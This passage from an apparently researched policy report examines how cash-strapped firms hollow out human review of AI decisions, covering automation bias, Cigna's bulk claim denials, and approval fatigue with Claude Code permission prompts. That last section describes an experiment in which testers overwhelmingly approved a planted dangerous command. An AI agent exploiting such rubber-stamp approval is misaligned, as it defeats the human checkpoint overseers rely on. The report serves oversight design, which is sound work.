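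*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up each search sooner. More time may not fix this. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on whether the answers were right, helped people find more rare targets, and these bursts also caused more false alarms.

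A firm that restored its reviewers' hours might therefore still catch a smaller share of errors than it once did. Planting known errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a way to pay reviewers fairly, looks more promising because it makes errors less rare and lets the firm give reviewers feedback. But reviewers may learn to spot only the kinds of error the firm plants.

### Automation bias

Participants in the rare-target experiments got no advice from a machine. A reviewer of AI output usually sees the AI's answer first, which adds the problem of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People with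 a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

Time pressure seems to affect how heavily people rely on bad advice more than how often they follow it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images with software. Under time pressure, participants did not show automation bias more often, but they gave the AI's answer more weight, and their performance fell further when that answer was wrong. However, time pressure hurt people less overall when they had AI help than when they worked alone. A firm that looked only at average accuracy might think its hurried reviewers were coping well and miss the cases in which the AI misled them.

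Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. Evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, which included all four that found no bias. A firm that leaves review to experts who care about the result may therefore see less automation bias than these experiments suggest, while a firm that uses low-paid contractors with a daily quota is closer to the laboratory conditions.

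### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx system is the best-known example of human review in name only. The software compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it, and sends mismatches to a doctor for denial. The system reportedly led doctors to spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, enough time to read about five words. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds. Another doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months, according to one of the monthly scorecards Cigna used to track its doctors' output.

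Cigna had often been paying these claims without any review before it began denying them. In 2014, for example, it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. According to a company presentation, Cigna was paying for the test in all cases, and the change would produce an estimated 17,800 or more denials and save about $2.4 million a year. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of a full review, so the change made financial sense only if the doctor's part in each denial cost very little.

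Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings. It has since defended itself more fully in a federal class action that patients filed in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

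Bulk review works only if the rule being applied has no exceptions that depend on a patient's history. In that case, a doctor who checks the rule carefully once may not need to spend long on each of 50 claims that break it in the same way. Former employees said that doctors never saw the patients' records, which they would have needed to check for such exceptions.

The courts have not yet decided who is right. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six original plaintiffs. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' demand for unpaid benefits but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them and violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, the judge objected to reading the insurance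 plan to require only that a medical director "pushes the button". When ruling on a motion to dismiss, though, a judge has to assume that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) and proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by October 29, 2026. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how long its doctors spent on each claim.

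### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that asks permission for each risky step can send its user dozens of requests in an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues call the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best published figures come from the AI developer Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

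The 97 percent approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more revealing. They evidently read some of what it shows them, and a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, though testers who click through quickly may also have seen the most requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same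 commands.

Anthropic sells the agent, and it used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

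People can stop approving each of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This requires someone to watch the agent, and a firm that has just halved its engineering staff may not have enough people to do that.

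On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Many customers who had not chosen a different setting therefore lost a human checkpoint that day, regardless of their finances.

### Reviewing fewer cases, more carefully

Some human review adds so little that a firm should cut it even when money is plentiful. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, even though the AI and the radiologists were often using the same information. Moehring suggests that automating the cases in which the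 AI is confident and moving people to harder ones may work better than having them check everything.

Reviewing only the riskiest cases could catch more errors in less time, as an invented example shows. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims a month, ten of which contain a serious AI error. Reviewers spend 500 hours checking all of them, or three minutes per claim, and catch 27 percent of the errors, an average of 2.7 a month. The insurer then cuts review time to 250 hours and has reviewers check only the riskiest 1,000 claims, for 15 minutes each. If nine of the ten errors are in that group and reviewers now catch 60 percent of them, they find an average of 5.4 a month, twice as many as before in half the time.

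The result depends on the insurer knowing where the errors are likely to be. If only three of the ten errors are among the claims it considers risky, reviewers will find about two a month, fewer than before. An AI system that makes errors with high confidence would cause this problem, because those errors would be in claims that nobody reads. The insurer therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of the claims it considers low-risk.

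### A test for erosion

A distressed firm that only wants to save wages can also describe its cuts as selective review. One can tell the difference by checking whether the firm measured how many errors it caught before and after the change.

To check whether a change in review policy has weakened oversight, the firm should plant the same kinds of error before and after the change and record what share is caught each time. A plain count of caught errors can't settle this, because it falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop looking. The firm should spread the planted errors across all its cases, including those that no person will read, since software may catch some of them. Suppose people and software together caught 60 percent before the change. If they still catch at least 60 percent afterward, the firm has cut a cost without weakening its checks on those kinds of error, but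 if they catch only 40 percent, its oversight has eroded. The firm should also track the most harmful errors separately, because the overall share could hold steady even if fewer of those are caught.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors. With 100 in each period, a fall in the share caught from 60 to 50 percent could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. With 400 in each period, the margin is about 7 points. At $3 per review, checking all 800 would cost $2,400, and the firm would also have to prepare the errors and correct the records afterward. Nearly all firms could afford that, although one struggling to make payroll may have nobody free to organize it.

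Anthropic made such a comparison before it changed its default, but customers can't assume the results apply to their own systems. According to ProPublica, Cigna's 2014 presentation covered the expected savings and even the "negative customer experience", but ProPublica mentions no estimate of how many of the 17,800 denials would be wrong.

A firm that cut review without first measuring how well it worked can still make part of the before-and-after comparison if it kept its files. Independent reviewers could recheck a random sample of decisions from both periods, without knowing which period each came from, and count the errors that got through. They would also need to know how often the AI was wrong in each period. Otherwise, the count could stay low because the AI had improved, even if the firm's reviewers had stopped catching its mistakes.

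## Which safety requirements held when firms ran short of money

Lawmakers in many industries have tried to stop firms from cutting safety staff or skipping precautions. Few researchers have compared how such laws work at distressed and healthy firms, so most of the evidence shows only whether a requirement worked at all. Five questions help to judge whether it would also hold at a firm short of money:

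1. Can the firm drop the requirement without anyone outside noticing? An inspector can spot a missing checkpoint more easily than a heavier caseload.
2. Who chooses and pays the overseer? People are slow to criticize a client who decides whether to hire them again.
3. Does the penalty reach a firm with few assets? A judgment-proof firm has little to fear from a fine it could never pay.
4. Does scrutiny increase as the firm's finances get worse? A routine inspection may come long after the cuts.
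5. Does anyone measure how good the review is, or only whether it took place? If nobody measures quality, nominal review is the cheapest way to comply.

### Fixed staffing minimums

In January 2004 California became the first US state to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for hospitals, starting with one nurse for every six patients on medical and surgical wards. A hospital can't easily hide a violation, because inspectors can count nurses and patients, and the nurses know when a colleague is missing.

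Hospitals used more registered nurses after California's nurse staffing law, according to Healthforce Center at UCSF's *Assessing the Impact of California’s Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*. McHugh, Brooks Carthon and colleagues (2012) found that staffing improved almost as much at safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who can't pay, as at other hospitals. This is the best sign that a fixed minimum can hold where money is tight, though many of these hospitals receive public funding that a distressed private firm couldn't count on. The UCSF data also stop in 2007, before the recession.

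The benefit to patients is less certain, since the UCSF researchers found no clear effect on the quality measures most closely tied to nursing. Hospitals may have paid for the extra nurses by cutting something the law didn't cover. The same dispute arose when California extended minimum ratios to psychiatric hospitals in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling* reports that one hospital cut other staff and blamed the cost of the ratios. A nurses' union official replied that nothing in the rule required those cuts. Both could be right, because a rule that protects one kind of worker leaves a manager free to save money on the rest. Similarly, a firm required to keep a minimum number of AI reviewers might dismiss the engineers who test the system.

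According to Holland & Knight (2026), a new California law also raises the penalties for having fewer nurses than the minimum and treats each day as a separate violation, so a hospital that is short of nurses for 30 days commits 30 violations. This is a strong deterrent for a hospital with money, but less so for one that expects to close.

A staffing rule can also fail before any firm breaks it. In 2024 the US government set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes. According to GIV Healthcare, each home needed a registered nurse on site at all times and 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses. A home with 100 residents would have needed about 44 eight-hour shifts a day. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that industry groups and Republican-led states sued, calling the rule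 an existential threat to nursing homes.

The government withdrew the minimums in December 2025, before homes had to meet them. The health department, HHS (2025), presented the repeal as a way to expand care in rural and tribal areas. Its Medicare agency issued the *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) as an interim final rule, which let it act before collecting comments. Nursing homes could not have hidden missing nurses for long, so they had a reason to fight the minimums together. The weak finances of some homes became an argument for dropping the minimums for all of them.

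### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

Many laws require a firm to hire an outside auditor but let the firm choose and pay that auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this conflict of interest. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit.

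Under the old system's strict rules, the regulator could strip an auditor of certification for a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors falsely reported pollution readings as below the legal limit in 29 percent of audits.

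The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

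Auditors working under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had passed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so much of the improvement must come from better incentives, not just better auditors. The plants cut their emissions by 28 percent, mostly at the dirtiest sites, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

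The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will win business despite the rechecks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor has reason to skip the work.

A plant short of cash has the most to gain from shopping for a cheap audit, and the system Duflo and colleagues tested prevents this by fixing the fee and assigning the auditor. The plant can still skip the audit. In both years, about 30 percent of the plants under the new system submitted no report, much as before, although the law allowed the regulator to cut off their water and electricity. The study also wasn't about financial distress, and the audit fees came from money raised for the experiment,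 which would have hidden any trouble that poorer plants had in paying.

In 2015, Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state, with plants paying a set fee. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programs, attributes this partly to an unusual consensus, since a court had ordered the audits and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system wasn't working. The American nursing-home rule had no such consensus.

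A regulator could apply the same method to AI by assigning auditors to recheck a random sample of a firm's automated decisions. The surprise rechecks in Gujarat served much the same purpose as planting errors among a reviewer's cases.

### Money set aside in advance

*Financial assurance* is money, a bond or insurance that a firm arranges in advance to pay for carrying out a duty or for harm. It directly addresses the problem of the judgment-proof firm, because the money is available even if the firm goes bankrupt.

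*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied how a bond requirement affected oil and gas producers in Texas. A producer must eventually plug its wells, and a bankrupt one may leave *orphan wells* for the state to deal with. A 2001 law required every producer to obtain a bond when it renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers that had a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a producer's safety record and ability to pay for damage, so a safer producer could save money immediately.

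Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before Texas introduced the requirement and about three a month afterward, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Orphan wells fell by 65 percent relative to the number of leases, violations of water-protection rules by 25 percent, and *blowouts*, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, by 69 percent. The fall in blowouts shrinks to 51 percent when Boomhower uses neighboring Louisiana to allow for changes that affected both states. The other rules Texas changed around that time were mostly procedural, so they are less likely to explain these declines.

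However, a bond covers damage only up to its value. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the state's bill for cleaning up orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, because there are more wells, they are deeper, and the work costs more. Producers can also pass the duty to plug a well to another firm by transferring the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue, and that owners are less likely to plug wells that have changed hands. A company that deploys AI could similarly move its riskiest automated decisions to a contractor with few assets.

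Some US states let coal companies *self-bond*, which means that regulators accept a company's promise to restore the land, backed by its own balance sheet, instead of money. *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (Insurance Journal, 2016) reports that three large companies that went bankrupt within ten months left about $3.6 billion in self-bonds. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that coal was the only kind of mining or energy extraction it had reviewed where federal rules allowed self-bonding.

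A similar failure affected benefits for miners with black lung disease. The Labor Department had let three coal companies insure themselves without requiring enough collateral. When the companies went bankrupt, their collateral covered 3 percent of what they owed, and $865 million of liabilities moved to a public fund, according to a summary of GAO's findings by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020).

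Compulsory insurance could change a distressed firm's decision about AI review. In the earlier example, such a firm valued a $3 review at only $1.84. An insurer would have to pay for the firm's errors even if the firm failed. If the insurer discounted its expected savings at 8 percent, it could lower the premium by about $4.12 for each reviewed case. The firm would keep the review because it would get this reduction right away, and the reduction is more than the review costs. This works only if the insurer can tell real review from nominal review, perhaps by asking for the results of tests with planted errors.

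### Closer scrutiny of firms in trouble

In 2003 the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department, noted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had special procedures for watching airlines more closely when they were in financial distress.

In December 2005, a seaplane belonging to Chalk's Ocean Airways lost its right wing shortly after takeoff from Miami, and all 20 people on board died. The airline had failed to find and properly repair cracks in the wing. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a report for the National Transportation Safety Board, examined why the FAA had not stepped up its inspections. Under the FAA's guidance, the airline's finances and staff turnover should have prompted the agency to step them up.

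The trouble was partly that two agencies each had half of the information. A financial analyst at the Department of Transportation learned from the FAA's inspector that Chalk's had canceled flights several times for maintenance. The analyst asked the inspector about the airline's safety record. After hearing the answer, and knowing that the airline had a possible buyer, the analyst put off a decision and told Chalk's to report future cancellations. The FAA did not change its inspection program.

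A government review in 2005 also found that the guidance didn't specify when or how to adjust inspections. Few inspectors asked for financial data, and one airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in their database. In March 2006 the FAA introduced a scoring system. Inspectors look for three signs of trouble: delayed spending on things such as training and equipment, sales of assets, and the loss of valuable suppliers. An airline showing all three signs gets 1 or 2 out of 10 for financial stability, while one showing none gets at least 8. Inspectors combine this with scores for safety and the workforce, and must begin a formal risk review if the total is low.

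Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. Before Republic Airways went bankrupt in 2016, inspectors knew that its share price had collapsed and that it was cutting flights for lack of pilots, but they didn't think this made the airline riskier. They didn't change their inspections dramatically after the bankruptcy either.

The inspectors' skepticism has some basis. The FAA once tried to keep a list of distressed airlines but couldn't defend its ratings, and Groff found that research linking airlines' finances to accidents had produced conflicting results. In one of the clearer findings, Noronha and Singal (2004) associated each letter grade in an airline's bond rating with a difference of about 10 percent in the risk of an accident or incident, but only the largest airlines issue bonds. A weak link between finances and accidents might even mean that scrutiny works. Rose suggested that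 FAA inspections may explain why low profits predicted accidents less strongly at large airlines than at small ones.

The FAA's more thorough inspection system took more staff per airline than the one it replaced, so the agency first applied it to only ten large carriers. A regulator of AI would face the same staffing problem in a recession, when many firms get into trouble and need closer scrutiny at once.

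American bankruptcy law has a simpler trigger for oversight in health care. When a hospital or nursing home files for bankruptcy, the court must order a *patient care ombudsman* unless it finds that patients don't need the protection. The ombudsman is an independent person who monitors the quality of care and reports to the court at least every 60 days. The US trustee, a government official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints the ombudsman, so the business doesn't choose its own overseer.

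A bankruptcy filing is much harder to overlook than a falling share price, but it comes late. Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines' service was worse before bankruptcy than during it. If hospitals follow the same pattern, an ombudsman appointed after the filing arrives after the most dangerous months. No one seems to have measured well whether ombudsmen improve care, either.

### Personal responsibility

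A bankrupt firm may be unable to pay a fine, but its managers usually still have savings and careers to protect. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime uses this incentive by holding named people responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. It began in March 2016 and covered banks and insurers by the end of 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The regulator later fined TSB's chief information officer for failings in the bank's computer migration.

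The evidence that the regime changed behavior comes mostly from the people it covers. Mondaq describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The survey suggested that banks had become more cautious about risk, with less evidence of change among other staff. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reports a greater sense of responsibility among senior managers, and continuing debate about enforcement and whether the rules drive talented people away. Managers have a reason to say that they take their duties seriously, so these answers are weak evidence that fewer customers came to harm.

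Legal scholars are more doubtful. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concludes that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* (2022) warns that rigid enforcement could encourage firms to tick boxes and treat compliance as proof of a good culture. Knight Capital's narrowly worded certificate of its risk controls is an American example of box-ticking.

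None of this research compares distressed banks with healthy ones. In theory, personal responsibility should remain fairly effective when a firm is in distress, because the penalty doesn't depend on the firm's survival. But TSB's chief information officer was fined five years after the failure, and a manager trying to get through the next three months may not look that far ahead. The person responsible for a system may also have no control over its budget. A rule for AI would therefore need to cover the finance chief who cuts the review team as well as the manager who runs it.

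### How the designs compare

The table applies the five questions to each design.

| Design | Hard to drop unseen? | Independent overseer? | Penalty reaches a firm with few assets? | Scrutiny rises with distress? | Measures quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse ratios | Yes | Yes, state inspectors | Only partly | No | No, only numbers of nurses |
| Gujarat audits | Yes, if the regulator pursues missing reports | Yes, though plants now pay a set fee | Only partly | No | Yes, through rechecks |
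| Texas bonds | Yes, at license renewal | Partly: the firm pays the insurer | Yes, up to the value of the bond | Partly, through premiums | Partly, through premiums |
| Airline inspections | Depends on the inspector | Yes, government inspectors | Yes, an airline can lose its right to fly | On paper, but often not in practice | Partly |
| UK senior managers | No | Partly: the firm appoints the managers, regulators enforce | Yes, managers can pay personally | No | No |

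The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat audits and the Texas bonds. Bonds guarantee money for victims, which audits don't, but bonds reveal little about how well anyone checks a firm's work. An assigned auditor can measure that, so a rule for AI could require both and use the auditor's findings to help set the price of the insurance. Requiring both would cost more than requiring either one alone.

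### When the requirement drives firms out

The main objection to all these designs is that a firm close to failure may not survive the extra cost. If it closes, its employees lose their jobs and its customers lose a service, which could be worse than weak oversight.

The Texas bond requirement drove some producers out of the industry. About 10 percent normally left each year, and the requirement raised that by 5 to 7 percentage points. The smallest fifth of producers had revenue of at most about $27,000 a year. Their exit rate rose from about 17 percent in the year before the requirement took effect to 28 percent in the year it did, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent.

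But the producers with the worst environmental records were among those that left, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests this production may have done more harm than good. In this case, driving out firms that could operate only by leaving their cleanup costs to others was part of how the policy worked.

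The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. The UCSF researchers found no connection between California's original ratios and the general fall in hospital profit margins that followed. Other researchers compared California hospitals with hospitals in other states and found that margins fell significantly at some of the California hospitals.

The psychiatric staffing ratios have had more visible effects. The California Hospital Association estimated their cost at more than $145.2 million, including $37.5 million for recruiting and training, according to *California psych staffing rules could cost hospitals $145.2M* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The estimate may be high, because the association opposed the rule's timing. But *Making a bad situation worse*, also in Becker's, reports that four counties lost 15 percent of their psychiatric beds. One health system temporarily closed 21 beds, ten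 of them for children under 12, and some young patients waited for days in emergency rooms.

Hospitals had hired more than 1,100 nurses by mid-May and still had several hundred jobs to fill, so some of these beds may have closed for lack of nurses even where hospitals had the money to pay them. Introducing the requirement more slowly might have kept more beds open. In Texas, another producer can take over an oil lease, but a child in a mental health crisis may have no other hospital nearby. The objection is therefore strongest where nobody can quickly replace a firm that closes.

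Mandatory AI audits would also cost small firms more per decision than large ones. An auditor who checks 400 decisions gets about the same precision whether the firm made 50,000 decisions that year or five million. A $20,000 audit would cost the small firm 40 cents per decision and the large one less than half a cent. A regulator could limit the burden by charging firms by the number of decisions they automate and paying auditors from a common pool, as in Gujarat.

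Unlike a hospital without nurses, a firm that can't afford to oversee its AI can stop using AI for its riskiest decisions and keep operating, provided it still employs people who know how to make those decisions.

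## How current AI oversight rules would fare at a distressed firm

This section compares the rules that apply to firms using AI by applying them to an invented consumer lender with 200 employees and $40 million in annual revenue. In December 2026 the lender has $12 million in cash and is losing $2 million a month, so its money will last until June 2027. An AI model scores every application, and 40 reviewers check the 6,000 a week that it recommends refusing, spending about 12 minutes on each. Managers propose keeping only eight of the reviewers.

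Cutting 32 jobs at $80,000 a year each would save about $213,000 a month, enough to keep the lender going for roughly three more weeks. The eight remaining reviewers could either spend less than two and a half minutes on each refusal or check a fifth of them as carefully as before.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not affect this decision, because they regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, not the companies that use them.

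### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires such software to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

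Neither article specifies how many reviewers a firm needs or how long they must have for each case. The lender could keep its eight best people and argue that it complied. A regulator could answer that two and a half minutes per refusal doesn't give reviewers the necessary support, but no court has decided such a case.

Article 27 might expose the staffing cut more directly. Firms that use AI to assess credit must describe their human oversight in an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights, send the results to the authorities and update the assessment when it goes out of date. The lender would therefore have to record the cut, though the Act doesn't clearly require it to send the update to anyone.

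National authorities enforce these duties. For regulated lenders, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount applies. If the lender's figures were in euros, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million, less than half of what the cut would save in a year.

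The high-risk duties for credit assessment would begin about six months after the lender ran out of money. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Older European rules would give applicants some protection in the meantime. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means and generally entitles people to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, also lets applicants ask for human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. But these rights mainly help people who know about them and ask.

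### Colorado

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law covers more financial firms but no longer requires them to assess the system's impact or maintain a risk management program. Goodwin suggests that fear of liability may lead firms to do these things anyway. A distressed firm with no assets left to lose is less likely to do so.

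The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines meaningful human review unusually well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the AI's output and not default to it. A doctor signing off on claims in bulk would have trouble meeting this definition.

However, the lender owes this review only to people who ask for it after a bad outcome. If refused borrowers asked as often as people contested Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 (11.5 percent), the lender would get 690 requests a week. Eight reviewers could spend about 21 minutes on each request, which is more time than the current 40 reviewers spend on each case. The lender could therefore comply with the law without anyone reviewing the other 5,310 refusals.

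The lender also only has to provide review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm with six months of cash can easily argue that it can't afford much review. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the attorney general's proposed rules list factors for judging what is reasonable and include a presumption that some applicants should get a review. Where feasible, the reviewer would also have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the AI's help. These rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26, and the attorney general must adopt final ones by January 1.

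Letters to applicants could reveal that nobody had checked a decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require firms to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, a bank tells a customer that an automated system was the "sole basis" for sending a debt to collections. But federal law already requires a lender that refuses a loan to send a notice, and the draft would let the lender add only instructions for getting more information and exercising the applicant's rights. Letters about loan refusals, the lender's most common adverse decision, could therefore leave out the human reviewer's role.

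#### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation it considers fixable before taking action. If the lender refuses someone on January 15, it has until mid-February to send the letter. The applicant might ask for a review, wait a month for a useless one and complain in mid-March. Even if the attorney general sent a notice that day, the 60 days would end in mid-May, a month before the lender ran out of cash. The attorney general can skip the 60-day period for knowing or repeated violations, but would first need evidence of them.

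Finding evidence takes staff, but the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days of work a week for the whole state. Existing staff can help, but they have other laws to enforce. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", as Crenshaw (2026) notes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw objects that the promise isn't binding and that businesses need a year to prepare. The promise would make early action against the distressed lender over thin review even less likely.

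Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A hundred violations could in principle cost the lender $2 million, but that would matter far less to a firm that will run out of cash by June than to a healthy one.

People who suffer unlawful discrimination can still sue under other laws, but they may not recover all their losses. Colorado divides fault between the deploying firm and the developer. If a court awarded a loan applicant $50,000 and assigned 80 percent of the fault to a lender that had since failed, the applicant might collect only $10,000 from the developer. The act also voids contracts in which either company agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory use of AI. This keeps the lender responsible for its own mistakes, but also prevents a wealthy developer from agreeing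 in advance to cover the lender's share.

### California's two approaches

California's rules on automated decisions, which firms must follow from January 1, could give a lender a reason to keep its reviewers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the AI's output, analyze it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

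If a lender stopped checking four-fifths of its refusals, the rules would apply to the unchecked ones. The lender would then have to tell people in advance about the automation and let them either opt out or appeal to a person. That extra cost would reduce the savings from cutting human review. It would also give the lender a reason to have eight reviewers click through all 6,000 refusals and claim that a person was involved in each.

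Colorado's draft takes nearly the opposite approach. The October version would presume that the AI influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the AI's output and the final decision matched it. A firm could rebut this presumption by showing that the review was independent. Crenshaw objects that the presumption gives firms less reason to have human review at all. The objection has some merit, but the presumption also makes it harder for a firm to avoid the law through nominal review.

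California's incentive would have little effect on this lender. The rules are based on the state's privacy law, which exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exemption applies to most of the information in a consumer loan application, even though the rules name lending as a covered field.

California's SB 1120 has applied to health insurers since January 2025. It bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona and Texas have passed similar laws, and the National Law Review lists a Colorado law on AI in health coverage decisions, HB 26-1139, that takes effect on January 1.

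If the lender were a California health insurer, it couldn't let software issue the denials that its eight remaining clinicians had no time to read. It would have to slow down, approve more requests or hurry the clinicians. SB 1120 sets no maximum caseload, so hurrying them would be the cheapest choice. State insurance regulators could find out from complaints or by examining files, but nothing would prompt them to look when the other clinicians lost their jobs.

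### Guidance for banks

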